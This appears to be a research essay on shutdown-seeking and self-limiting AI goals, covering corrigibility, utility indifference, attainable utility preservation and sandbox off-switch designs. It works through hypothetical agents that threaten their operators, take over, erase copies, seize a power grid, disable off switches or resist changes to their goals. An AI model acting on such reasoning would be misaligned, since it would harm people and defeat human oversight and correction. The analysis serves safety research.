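In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) showed that a small change in rewards can make an agent seek its own death. They studied an idealised agent that knows how its environment works and maximises its expected future reward. They defined death as receiving no further observations or rewards, and proved that for such an agent it is equivalent to an absorbing state with a reward of 0. The agent avoids certain immediate death if no reward is negative and some available action is worth more than 0, but takes it whenever it can if all rewards are negative.

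For example, an agent that earns 0.6 per step forever at γ = 0.9 values its future at 6, compared with 0 for death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes its future worth −4, so death is better. Subtracting the same amount from every reward usually leaves the best plan unchanged, but here it changes the plan because the value of death stays at 0.

Goldstein and Robinson mention negative rewards as a possible way to build in the shutdown goal. But an agent with only negative rewards will stay on if reaching the switch is worse than never shutting down. Suppose it gets −0.1 per step where it is, and has to go through five steps at −1 each to reach the switch. At γ = 0.9, staying on forever gives a total discounted reward of −1, while reaching the switch gives about −4.1, so the agent should stay on. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because shutdown isn't immediately available, but a system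 that has to earn access to its switch is in this position.

Designers might also reward a system for progress towards its switch. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses a simple environment in which even a small reward for an intermediate state can keep an agent there forever, because it can stay in that state but can rarely return to the real goal. Rewarding progress towards a switch carries a similar risk. If pressing the switch gives a single reward of 10 and standing next to it gives 0.2 per step, an agent with γ = 0.99 can collect a discounted total of 20 by standing there forever, so it should never press the switch.

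### Misbehaving to get switched off

A system that wants to be off has a reason to make people switch it off. Nate Soares and colleagues raised this objection in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. Goldstein and Robinson distinguish two versions. The system might do real harm to alarm its operators into switching it off, or the operators might switch it off so often that it is useless to them.

Suppose a system's only goal is to be switched off, and its operators will certainly do this once it finishes an honest task that takes 100 steps. If it threatens them instead, there is a 90 percent chance that they will switch it off after five steps, and otherwise they never will. If being switched off is worth 1, discounted by γ = 0.99 per step, the task is worth about 0.37 to the system and the threat about 0.86, so the system should make the threat.

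Goldstein and Robinson suggest a "slow shutdown" as a remedy. If the system misbehaved, the operators would reduce its computing power until it was almost off and could do nothing to speed up its shutdown. In the example, this state would have to last at least 85 steps to make the honest task the better plan. Computing power would also have to stay above the threshold that defines shutdown, or the threat would achieve its purpose immediately. The operators would therefore have to keep a threatening system partly on, when most people's first response would be to switch it off.

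A more patient system, with a γ above about 0.9989 in the example, would do the task without this penalty. But patience also makes preparation more attractive. Given a switch that works 99.8 percent of the time and can be pressed only once, such a system would first spend a step making the switch fully reliable, if it could. A less patient system would press an available switch at once, but its impatience would also make it look for shortcuts when the switch is out of reach.

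Goldstein and Robinson regard misbehaviour as evidence that the designers chose the wrong obstacles. If a system meant to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing images, the operators can switch it off, change the incentives and try again. This approach is reasonable for disturbing images, but much less reassuring if serious damage is the quickest way to alarm the operators, because the system's goal gives no weight to the damage.

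Soares and colleagues favoured making a system indifferent to being switched off, by adjusting its goal so that being switched off is worth exactly as much to it as staying on. This balance is fragile. If both are worth 10 and a new opportunity raises the value of staying on to 10.1, the system has a reason to stop people from switching it off unless the adjustment is updated to match. Thornley (2024) proves more general theorems in *The shutdown problem*, which suggest that agents satisfying some harmless-looking conditions will often try either to prevent or to cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when doing so sacrifices something they value.

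### Making sure of staying off

An agent that wants to be off permanently may also act to prevent its revival. Goldstein and Robinson think that such an agent may have less reason to take precautions than one that wants to be off temporarily. An agent that expects to wake up might first set up defences so that nobody can permanently disable it while it is off, especially if it has a second goal to pursue afterwards.

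That comparison seems doubtful whenever someone could restart the system. A system that wants to stay off has a reason to erase its copies and disable anyone who might restore them, while one that wants only to shut down once, and doesn't care what follows, has no reason to prevent a restart or protect itself. In the table above, erasing the copies was worth 0.05 to the agent, and this value disappears only if nobody can restart the agent. Goldstein and Robinson add that a system that regards all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure none of them keeps running.

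They also consider a system that expects people to stop it from ever trying again if an attempt at shutdown fails. It might then have a reason to disempower humanity first. They reply that a direct attempt at shutdown is more reliable because people may block a takeover, and that people can always let the system shut down instead of resisting.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on what people do after a failed takeover. Suppose a direct attempt at shutdown works with probability 0.98, while a takeover succeeds half the time and, if it succeeds, makes shutdown certain. If people respond to a failed takeover by confining the system and keeping it on, the takeover plan leads to shutdown with probability 0.5, so the direct attempt is better. If they respond by switching the system off, the takeover plan leads to shutdown either way, so it is better than the direct attempt. Switching off a system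 may be the safest response once it has rebelled, but a system that expects this response has a reason to rebel.

A shutdown-seeking system could also leave other AI systems behind when it shuts down. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to build helpers that seek shutdown too, because it would face the same risk as human designers, that a helper might acquire the wrong goal. But this risk matters to the system only if the helper could delay the system's shutdown. What helpers do after that shutdown has no effect on the system's goal, so it gains nothing by making them safe for anyone else.

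### A switch within easy reach

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) tries to reduce these problems by making one form of shutdown fast and easy. The system runs inside two nested sandboxes, barriers that restrict what a program can do. The inner one is weak enough that any worrying ability would let the system break out of it, and a simple, reliable off switch is just outside. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it. If the system can't reach the switch, it pursues a second goal, such as being helpful.

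This design aims to bring a dangerous system as close as possible to the first row of the table. A system that can reach the switch would have little to gain from changing the world first. Conitzer still worries that it might delay to make conditions more favourable, or create other AI systems to confirm that it is off. If instructed to complete every objective, it could also postpone shutdown until it had achieved its second goal, perhaps by making major changes to the world.

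The wording of the goal matters too. A system whose only goal is to press the button might find a way to press it without shutting down. If its only goal is to shut down, it might choose a destructive method. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the goal is to press the button and thereby shut down.

He sketches a proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous system, given four assumptions:

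- For every dangerous set of abilities, some strictly weaker set is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Before building the dangerous system, the developers test one whose abilities lie between the two.
- The system they test escapes and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

The conclusion follows easily, because the developers would have stopped before they reached the dangerous system. Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and offers the proof mainly to make them explicit. The third assumption requires that the system gain nothing by waiting, so a small chance of failure or revival can make this assumption false if the system is patient enough. Commercial developers would find the fourth hard to keep to, because each shutdown would tempt them to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

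## Goals that prize self-limitation

The landowner who wanted to give her field away for good was worse off with one option, the right to take it back. Other goals conflict with a wider range of options. A hermit may want to own almost nothing, a worker may want one day a week on which she cannot work, and an official may want no power beyond her office. These three want the limit for its own sake, though people also limit themselves to guard against their own later choices or to earn a reward.

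### Utility over menus

To represent such a goal, let u(x, M) be the value of getting outcome x from menu M. The value of facing the menu is the value of the best outcome on it:

V(M) = max u(x, M), over all outcomes x in M

Adding an outcome to a menu can't lower the highest utility an agent can reach if utility depends only on the outcome chosen. But if utility also depends on the menu itself, a larger menu can make every outcome worth less and leave the agent worse off.

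Suppose the hermit values bread at 3, honey at 4 and wine at 5, but loses 1.5 for each dish on the table beyond the first. With bread alone he gets 3. With bread and honey he eats the honey and gets 2.5, and with all three he drinks the wine and gets 2. A new dish harms him unless he values it at least 1.5 more than his best existing dish. He would get 5 from wine alone, so his goal is to have few options rather than to suffer hardship. An ascetic who simply disliked wine would have an ordinary goal, and a bottle on the table would be worthless to him but harmless.

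The worker objects to only one option. She values a day's rest at 6 if she can't work and at 4 if she can. If a day's work is worth 3 to her, she rests either way, but her rest is worth 2 less when the office is open. If work is worth 5, she works whenever the office is open and gets 5 instead of 6. Once the office is open, working is the better choice by her own standards, so choosing it isn't weakness of will.

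The official welcomes new options within her office but loses 3 points of value for each power she holds beyond it. Suppose her results are worth 10. She would refuse an emergency power that raised them to 12, because the penalty would leave her with 9, but she would accept one that raised them to 14, which would leave her with 11. A fixed penalty therefore restrains her only when the benefit of a new power is smaller than the penalty.

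One could object that "bread with no honey on the table" and "bread with honey on the table" are different outcomes. The hermit's preferences are then ordinary, and he can only gain from having more such outcomes within reach. This is correct, but the gain is an extra way to get rid of things, which gives him no reason to keep them.

The redescription must also specify whether an option to acquire an option counts. If the official turns down the emergency power but the offer stands, she can still accept it tomorrow. The standing offer is harmless if her goal counts only powers she holds, but if it counts powers she could get by accepting, the offer already makes her worse off by 3, and she would want someone to withdraw it.

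### Refusing something requires an offer

An agent can prefer a smaller menu to a larger one and still satisfy Menu-Independence, a condition that Thornley's theorems about shutdown assume. As Thorstad (2026) states it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, an agent that weakly prefers X to Y when choosing from one menu does so when choosing from every menu that contains both. The condition only constrains how the agent ranks options within each menu. The hermit satisfies it because extra dishes lower the value of wine, honey and bread equally, so he always ranks wine above honey and honey above bread.

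An official who never takes the largest budget on offer violates the condition. Given a choice between a small budget and a medium one, she takes the small one, but if a large budget is also on offer, she takes the medium one. If she would rather have the medium budget, adding the large one helps her even though she never takes it.

Thorstad notes that the economist Amartya Sen challenged Menu-Independence in 1993. Sen often used the example of fasting. A person with no food can starve but can't fast, so someone who wants to renounce food needs it to be available. Having food available is harmful only if the goal is to be without it, although both goals might look like self-denial to an observer.

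### An AI that values staying correctable

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. It should tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid deceiving its programmers, and tend to repair safety measures that break. It should also preserve the programmers' control over any new agents it builds.

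An AI that values being corrigible wants its operators to have options and wants to lack the means to obstruct them. This differs from wanting few options for itself. If the operators give it more permissions, a corrigible AI lets them, whereas an AI that prizes having few permissions has a reason to resist. Goldstein and Robinson accept a similar consequence of their own proposal, which is that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist having its shutdown goal removed because it would then be less likely to shut down.

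Soares and colleagues studied a small part of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function that makes the agent shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent should also build only successors that shut down when someone presses the button, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The obvious design scores the agent by its normal goal if nobody presses the shutdown button, and by how properly it shuts down if somebody does. Suppose the normal goal is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.3. The agent can give up 1 unit of the normal goal to either block the button or provoke the programmers, which raises the chance of a press to 0.9. It blocks the button if a proper shutdown is worth less than about 6.7, and provokes the programmers if it is worth more than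 about 10.2. Between these values it leaves the button alone. If the agent has to give up only 0.03 units to interfere, this safe range shrinks to between 9.9 and 10.005.

Soares and colleagues therefore examined a correction, adapted from work by Stuart Armstrong, that adjusts the value of shutdown for each act a that the agent might take beforehand:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

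U_N is the score on the normal goal and U_S is the score for shutting down properly. The design adds a term, f(a), to U_S, which makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed. The agent shuts down after a press, and it won't give up any score to change the chance of a press. But it chooses its earlier acts exactly as if nobody would ever press the button, which causes two problems.

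For instance, suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines, and making them obey a stop signal would lower its score on the normal goal by 0.001. Leaving this feature out would lower its shutdown score by 1,000 if someone pressed the button. The agent leaves it out because f(a) compensates for the whole 1,000, which makes the ability to shut down fully worthless to it.

The other problem involves a coin toss that gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and the normal goal is then worth 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button, so it expects 10 either way and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of conditional reasoning might solve this problem,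 but they considered the neglect of the stop signal harder to fix.

They also rejected two simpler designs. One adds penalties for deception, but the agent still has a reason to look for ways to mislead people that the penalties don't cover. They compared this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. The other makes the agent uncertain about its goal, which doesn't guarantee corrigibility. If the agent knows that it should maximise people's inner satisfaction but not how, it may study which drugs work best and resist anyone who tries to stop it.

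Later papers report partial successes. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) proves one agent design corrigible in a broad range of model worlds that meet certain constraints. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert any goal into one that accepts updates, and extends it to cover new agents. But Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that no single reward function can meet all five requirements throughout a certain class of environments. The class is demanding because it includes an act that permanently replaces the agent's rewards with a reward more than twice as high as any ordinary one. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) still treats stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem.

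### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, took a different approach, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designers give the agent a task and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. The agent loses reward when an act changes how well it could pursue those goals:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

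R(s, a) is the task reward for taking act a in state s, and ∅ is the act of doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the largest discounted reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it started in state s and took act a first. Both sums run over all the auxiliary goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, on which the agent could collect 6 and 4 after doing nothing, and λ is 0.5.

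| Act | Task reward | Attainable on the two goals | AUP reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 6 and 4 | 0 |
| Do the task carefully | 1 | 6 and 3 | 0.95 |
| Do the task and wreck the tools | 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.65 |
| Do the task and seize more tools | 1 | 10 and 7 | 0.65 |
| Give up the agent's own tools | 0 | 2 and 1 | −0.35 |

The formula penalises losing abilities as much as gaining them, so this agent won't give up power it already has. Turner and colleagues intended this, so that the agent would still be able to pursue the correct goal if the designers had specified the wrong one. In his thesis, Turner calls the resulting behaviour "option-preserving".

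Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains in what an agent can attain as well as losses. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, avoiding shutdown is a gain, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. In a small grid world test, the episode ended unless the agent disabled an off switch within two steps. The agent with full AUP left the switch alone, while the agent penalised only for losses disabled it.

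A version that looked only one step ahead also disabled the switch. The agent can do nothing for one step and still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now appears to change very little. If the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, the penalty before scaling is 1, compared with 250 when the alternative is shutdown (at γ = 0.996). The successful version simulated nine steps with a perfect model of the grid world, which is much easier than doing so in an open-ended environment.

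AUP penalizes an agent for departing from what would happen if it did nothing. If the operators will give the agent control of a factory unless it objects, AUP penalizes it for declining control but not for accepting it, whereas an agent that prized having little power would decline.

Reversing part of the formula so that it rewards losses of ability and penalises gains would be dangerous. In the example above, wrecking the tools would then score 1.35, more than doing the task carefully. An agent can reduce what it could achieve by giving up its permissions, but also by ruining the things it could have worked on. A designer who wants a modest agent therefore has to specify which powers it should lack, because an agent in a wrecked world would also have a low total of attainable reward.

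### Using power to secure powerlessness

The main objection to treating self-limitation as an exception is that an agent may need power to stay powerless. Suppose an AI's final goal is to have no control over a power grid. If it leaves the grid alone, there is a 5 percent chance each year that someone will permanently connect it. If it instead seizes the grid for a year and rebuilds the controls to lock itself out, the later risk falls to 0.1 percent a year. The table compares the two plans over twenty years.

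| What the goal counts | Leave the grid alone | Seize it, then lock itself out | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having no control in year 20 | 0.36 | 0.98 | Seize |
| The number of years without control | 12.2 | 18.8 | Seize |
| Never having had control | 0.36 | 0 | Leave |
| Whether the present act avoids taking control | 1 | 0 | Leave |

If only year 20 counts toward the AI's goal, it should seize the grid even with a 60 percent chance of being unable to give up control afterwards. The objection therefore succeeds against goals about a final state or a total, provided that the agent runs a real risk of acquiring power and has no gentler way to reduce that risk. For example, if its operators would install the lock on request, the AI should ask them to do so instead of seizing the grid.

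Goldstein and Robinson call this kind of behaviour entrenchment. For shutdown, they reply that an agent can't keep securing its goal once it is off. That reply helps less here, because an AI without control of the grid is still running and can keep guarding the lock. An agent that wanted no power at all would have to stop guarding it, but could do a great deal of damage first.

An AI with the goal of never having had power would not seize control of the grid. But if someone else connects it to the grid, the goal has failed for good, and the AI has no remaining reason to use its control sparingly or give it back.

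### Declining power when offered

An agent that merely declines power corresponds to the last row of the table. It refuses to take control now, and if it ends up in control, it hands control back if it can. It will probably end up connected to the grid, because it does nothing forceful to prevent that. It has still done all that its goal requires, though a maximiser would count this outcome as a failure.

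The maximiser can use an ordinary decision rule, which compares the probabilities of the final results and picks the best plan. The declining agent has to care about its own acts as well as their results. It therefore violates another of Thornley's assumptions, that an agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to its shutdown button.

Thorstad argues that an agent that respects human wishes would reject this assumption too, at least after someone has asked it to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it but, once told to drop it, would rather obey than keep it. Similarly, an agent can value staying on and still prefer complying with a shutdown request to blocking it. Thornley doubts that designers could easily train an aversion to manipulating shutdown buttons. Thorstad replies that an agent needs a specially trained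 aversion only if it otherwise cares very little about what people want.

An agent that declines power must also refuse to seize it today even if doing so would mean fewer seizures later, and it must give that refusal more weight than the benefits of its ordinary task. Nayebi's design gives deference to humans the highest priority, followed by keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having a low impact (measured by a version of AUP) and, last, doing the task. In his single-round model, the deference score depends only on whether the agent waits for human approval. The weights can enforce this order strictly because the task's value has an upper limit. Likewise, if no emergency power could add more than 4 to the official's results, a penalty above 4 would always make her refuse.

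The rule must also define declining. An agent that only avoids seizing power could still accumulate a great deal of it if power arrives automatically unless the agent objects. Silence therefore has to count as acceptance, at least when the agent knows about the offer and could easily refuse.

Declining power is not enough for corrigibility, which also includes repairing a broken off switch. An agent that never blocks the switch may have no reason to fix it. Soares and colleagues considered telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs", but warned that it might then spend significant resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. A limited duty, such as spending an hour a week testing the switch and reporting any fault, would cover ordinary breakdowns. If the agent treats the duty as a rule about what it does during that hour, it gains nothing by taking over the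 building to make the switch more reliable.

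## Agents that cannot trust their later choices

An agent that prizes self-limitation wants fewer options because limiting itself is part of its goal. An agent with an ordinary goal can also be better off with fewer options if it expects to choose later by standards it doesn't now share. Extra options that take nothing to keep never hurt an ideal chooser, but only because its later choices still serve its present goal.

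The economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied people who make a plan and later want to abandon it, although they have learned nothing new. He showed that when a reward's weight depends only on its delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals. Psychologists later found that a hyperbola fits many choices by animals and people better. In its simplest form,

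value = A/(1 + D)

A is the size of the reward and D is its delay, here in days. Suppose an agent that discounts this way can have a reward of 10 on day 5 or 15 on day 6.

| Day of judging | 10 on day 5 | 15 on day 6 | Preferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |

On day 0 the agent prefers the reward of 15, but on day 5 it will take the reward of 10. If it can delete the 10 on day 0, it gains 0.48 by its day-0 standard, so it should be willing to give up as much as 0.48 to do so. By its day-5 standard, it loses 2.5 from the deletion. Neither standard is mistaken, so having the option to take the 10 is harmful only when judged before day 4.

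According to Strotz, an agent that foresees the reversal can commit itself in advance or choose the best of the plans it will actually follow. Suppose a second contract offers 14 on day 7, worth 1.75 on day 0, and the agent must pick a contract now. An agent that doesn't foresee the reversal picks the first contract, expecting 2.14, and ends up with 1.67. An agent that foresees it picks the second. The option to take 10 on day 5 therefore leaves this agent with 1.75 instead of 2.14, a loss of 0.39, even though it never takes the 10.

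### Locks that are too strong or too weak

Deleting the 10 also removes a fallback. Suppose the payer of the 15 has a probability q of going bankrupt, and the agent will learn on day 5 whether this has happened. If the agent keeps both options, it takes the 10 whatever it learns, for a day-0 value of 1.67. If it deletes the 10, its expected day-0 value is (1 − q) × 2.14. Deletion is better only if q is below about 22 percent. Blocking the 10 unless the payer went bankrupt would be better than either plan, but the agent would need some way to do this.

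A weak lock can be worse than none. Suppose the agent can undo the deletion on day 5 for a fee of 2. It will pay, because the 8 left after the fee is more than 7.5. Judged from day 0, the fee reduces the reward's value from 1.67 to 1.33. The lock works only if breaking it costs more than 2.5.

### A cake that stays on the plate

Strotz's agent gives in whenever the tempting reward is close enough. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, allowed for an agent that resists but finds resisting unpleasant. They gave each item x two scores. The first, u(x), is its value when nothing else is on offer, and the second, v(x), measures how tempting it is. A menu M is worth

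V(M) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Both maxima run over the items on the menu. The agent eats the item with the highest sum of u and v, and the last term subtracts the strongest temptation on the menu.

Suppose salad has u = 4 and v = 0, and cake has u = 1 and v = 2. A menu with only salad is worth 4. If cake is added, the agent still chooses salad, because its u + v is 4 and the cake's is 3, but the cake's temptation lowers the menu's value to 2. The agent would therefore give up as much as 2 to have the cake taken off the menu. If the cake's v were 3.5, the agent would eat it, and the menu would be worth 1, the same as cake alone.

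Unlike the hermit, who dislikes every additional dish, this agent is harmed only by the strongest temptation. A second identical cake does no further harm, and neither does a bowl of soup that doesn't tempt the agent. This case also differs from Strotz's because the agent ends up choosing what it wanted all along.

Removing the temptation would work as well as removing the cake, because reducing v(cake) to 0 in the model raises the value of the larger menu to 4. A commenter on the blog post *To what degree do we have goals* would refuse to press a button that deleted a wish for peace on earth, but would press one that deleted a craving for heroin and consider the problem solved. An agent that protects its values may therefore still be willing to change its temptations.

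One objection is that an artificial agent need not find it hard to resist temptation. If it can ignore the cake without effort, v is 0 for every item and the cake is worthless but harmless. The model shows that an unused option can harm an agent that needs effort to resist it, but does not establish which agents need that effort.

### Two buttons

A later self may also have a different goal. Gallow imagines that Sia repeatedly chooses between two buttons. Her only goal is to push the left one as often as possible, but pushing it makes her want to push the right one as often as possible instead, and pushing the right one makes her want to push the left one again. Gallow uses the case to show that changing one's goal can be the best means of achieving it. If Sia protects her present goal by pushing only the right button, she never pushes the left one.

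Sia can make at most five left pushes in ten rounds, because each one creates a successor who wants to push the right button. If someone removed the right button and she had to push something in every round, she would push the left one ten times. Having the right button therefore means five fewer left pushes, which is a worse result by the goal she has at the start.

Most agents can deal with an expected change of goal more easily by preventing it. According to the standard view, as Tarsney describes it, a rational agent whose final goal is to make paperclips will by default want to stop anyone from tampering with that goal. Suppose such an agent can turn its wire into 60 paperclips now or wait for a better machine and make 100. There is a 50 percent chance that someone will change its goal first, after which it will use the wire for something else. Waiting would then produce an average of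 only 50 paperclips, so the agent should use the wire at once. But if it can protect its goal by giving up 20 paperclips, it should do so and wait, which leaves it with 80. Distrust of its later choices thus gives it a reason to resist being changed, and it should give up its options early only if resisting would mean giving up more than 40 paperclips.

Gallow finds that in many simple decisions, an agent with random desires is more likely than not to keep them. Suppose Sia will choose between two prizes, a and b, and changing her desires would make her choose a. If she keeps them, she can choose whichever prize she now prefers. She might also care about the change itself, so she has three results to compare: a after the change, a without it and b without it. If their values are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be best, so Sia keeps her desires two times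 in three. For the remaining third of goals, she prefers a after the change to keeping her present desires and choosing later.

### Does rationality require keeping a goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because doing so makes it better at achieving them. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that dropping a goal is not itself a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

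In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the wish overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it. On their view she is never irrational, because she paints as she should on the first day, and when she stops on the second she no longer has a goal that requires more painting.

The obvious reply is that she is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that it won't be blue unless she keeps wanting it. Southan and colleagues answer that discarding a necessary means is normally irrational, but not when the means is having the goal, because the agent fails to achieve the goal only after giving it up. Critics respond that the irrationality lies in choosing to neglect a necessary means, whether or not the agent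 still cares when the result arrives.

Much of the disagreement is about what it means to have a goal. The table scores three plans for Marian's second day. Under her present goal, a blue wall adds 1 to a plan's score, and the effort of painting that day subtracts 0.2.

| How Marian scores the second day | Keep the goal | Drop it | Switch to wanting a half-painted wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal she has on the first day | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
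| By the number of failures at a goal she still has | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| By whatever goal she has on the second day | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

The critics have the first row in mind, and it gives Marian a clear reason to press the button. The second row fits the timing argument, under which rationality permits her to drop the goal but does not guarantee that she will. An agent that followed the third row would look for goals that are easy to achieve.

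The critics seem right about any agent that wants the wall to be blue and plans ahead on that basis, since a blue wall is still blue whatever Marian wants at the time. The timing argument is more plausible for a goal such as "do whatever I have set myself to do", which lapses when the agent stops setting itself the task.

The same question arises for Strotz's agent. Deleting the 10 on day 0 is a gain because the agent scores day 5 by its day-0 standard, as in the first row. If it used the standard it will have on day 5, it would keep the 10.

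### Overrated candidates

An agent may keep its goal and still distrust its later judgement. *The Optimizer's Curse* (James Smith and Robert Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average. This happens because an option is more likely to be picked if its estimate is too high, and the largest error tends to grow with the number of options.

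The winner may disappoint the agent and still be better than anything on a shorter list. Adding options does harm only if some further condition holds, such as the new options being worse on average and harder to judge than the old ones. Suppose an agent has a reliable option worth exactly 5. It also considers speculative options whose true values are normally distributed with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. Its estimate of each has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The table gives the average true value of the option it picks.

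| Speculative options | Picking the highest raw estimate | Correcting the estimates first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 4.83 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 4.70 | 5.02 |
| 100 | 5.12 | 5.15 |

With ten speculative options, the highest raw estimate averages about 7.4, but the agent gets only 4.70. It would have done better with the reliable option alone. With a hundred speculative options, though, the best-looking one is usually good enough to make up for the errors.

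The correction is called Bayesian shrinkage. The agent moves each estimate towards the average for options of that kind, and moves it further the noisier the estimate is. In this example

corrected value = 4 + 0.2 × (estimate − 4)

The factor 0.2 is the variance of the true values, 1, divided by the variance of the estimates, 1 + 4. With this correction, a speculative option needs a raw estimate above 9 to beat the reliable one. The corrected value is the option's average true value given its estimate, so the agent replaces the reliable option only when switching improves its result on average, and the extra candidates can no longer lower its expected result.

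This remedy works only if the agent uses the right average and the right amount of noise. An agent that thinks its estimates are exact corrects nothing and gets the results in the middle column. Extra options can harm any agent that fails to correct its estimates properly, but only an agent that foresees its later self making this mistake has a reason to shorten its list. Even then, it would do better to write down the correction for its later self to apply.

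### One agent or several

Economists often model an agent with changing preferences as a series of players in a game, one for each day. In the example with two rewards, the agent still counts as a lone agent, one whose surroundings respond by fixed rules. The day-5 self takes the 10 if it is there and waits for the 15 if it isn't, whatever the day-0 self intends or expects. The day-0 self can therefore treat that behavior as a fact about the world.

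Sia's case becomes less clear if she can use a round to disconnect a button permanently. If she pushes the left button first, her successor will disconnect it, and she will get only one left push in ten rounds. She should therefore disconnect the right button first, which leaves nine rounds for pushing the left one. Her successor would reason the same way if given the chance, so the two are rivals, each acting on a forecast of the other, even though they share a body and never exist at the same time.

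A reader who considers such rivals separate agents can disregard Sia's contest. The exception for lone agents still holds, because in the example of the two rewards, the later self only reacts to the options available.

### Keeping to a plan without a lock

If an agent could follow the plan it made on day 0, it wouldn't need to delete anything. This approach, called resolute choice, means picking the best overall plan at the start and sticking to it, even when a different act would later have higher expected utility. The more orthodox view, sophisticated choice, is that the agent should predict what its later self will want to do and plan around that.

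Gallow compares the two in a case called Pay for Ignorance. Sia wants only paperclips, and she faces two choices in sequence. At the second stage, she can pay 1 paperclip to people who have analysed her program and predicted whether she will pay. If they predicted that she would, they have already given her 100 paperclips. At the first stage, she can pay 90 paperclips to avoid learning what they predicted. Their predictions are never wrong, and in Gallow's main version Sia is an evidential agent, which judges an act by what doing it indicates about how much she will get of what she wants.

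Once Sia knows the prediction, paying the 1 paperclip is no longer good news, so a sophisticated Sia would refuse and would expect to have received nothing in advance. If she stays ignorant, paying is good news because it tells her that she has the 100 paperclips. She therefore pays 90 to stay ignorant and then pays the 1, leaving her with 9. A resolute Sia doesn't spend the 90, because she pays the 1 even after learning the prediction, and she ends up with 99. Gallow adds that a sophisticated agent able to bind its future self would behave exactly like a resolute one. Sia should be willing to pay up to 90 paperclips for that ability.

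The case for resolve is strong here because Sia wants paperclips at both stages, and the resolute plan gets her more of them. Resolve is harder to defend on day 5 of Strotz's example, when the agent must give up 10 for something it values at 7.5 to satisfy a standard it no longer holds. After pushing the left button, a resolute Sia would have to keep pushing it for the sake of a goal she has lost entirely. Designers could build an agent that does this, but rationality alone would probably not lead the later self to cooperate.

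People seem to have some of this loyalty. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly review evidence that people persist with goals they have chosen, even when this looks irrational. They argue that persistence helps people allocate mental effort, protects a goal from interference, and keeps them motivated when there is no immediate reward.

An agent with imperfect resolve can still gain from a lock, but less. If Strotz's agent has a 90 percent chance of sticking to its plan, deleting the option to take the 10 is worth about 0.05 on day 0 instead of 0.48. The agent may then do better to keep the option, because it can plan to take the 10 only if the payer goes bankrupt, and simply deleting the option would rule that out.

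Resolve does not help Gul and Pesendorfer's agent in this way. The agent already eats the salad every time, and having the cake available still lowers its utility by 2.

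## Environments that reward an agent for visibly lacking options

An agent that trusts its later choices and doesn't want limits for their own sake may still do better without an option, because others treat it differently when it has that option. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

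Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an irrevocable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If she doesn't know about the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. She may also find the third party and pay him a small sum to release the buyer. And if she has already bound herself to a price of $19,000, there is no sale.

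Several of Schelling's other cases concern protection from threats. A time lock on a vault means that robbers gain nothing by threatening the staff, and some trucks carried signs stating that the driver couldn't control the alarm. A mandatory secret ballot stops voters from proving how they voted, which makes votes harder to sell but protects voters from coercion. Secrecy has to be mandatory because a bully could otherwise insist on an open vote.

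Losing an option can also attract partners. Schelling points out that corporations benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because few people would lend money to a corporation that could break its contracts without penalty.

### Harm from having a choice

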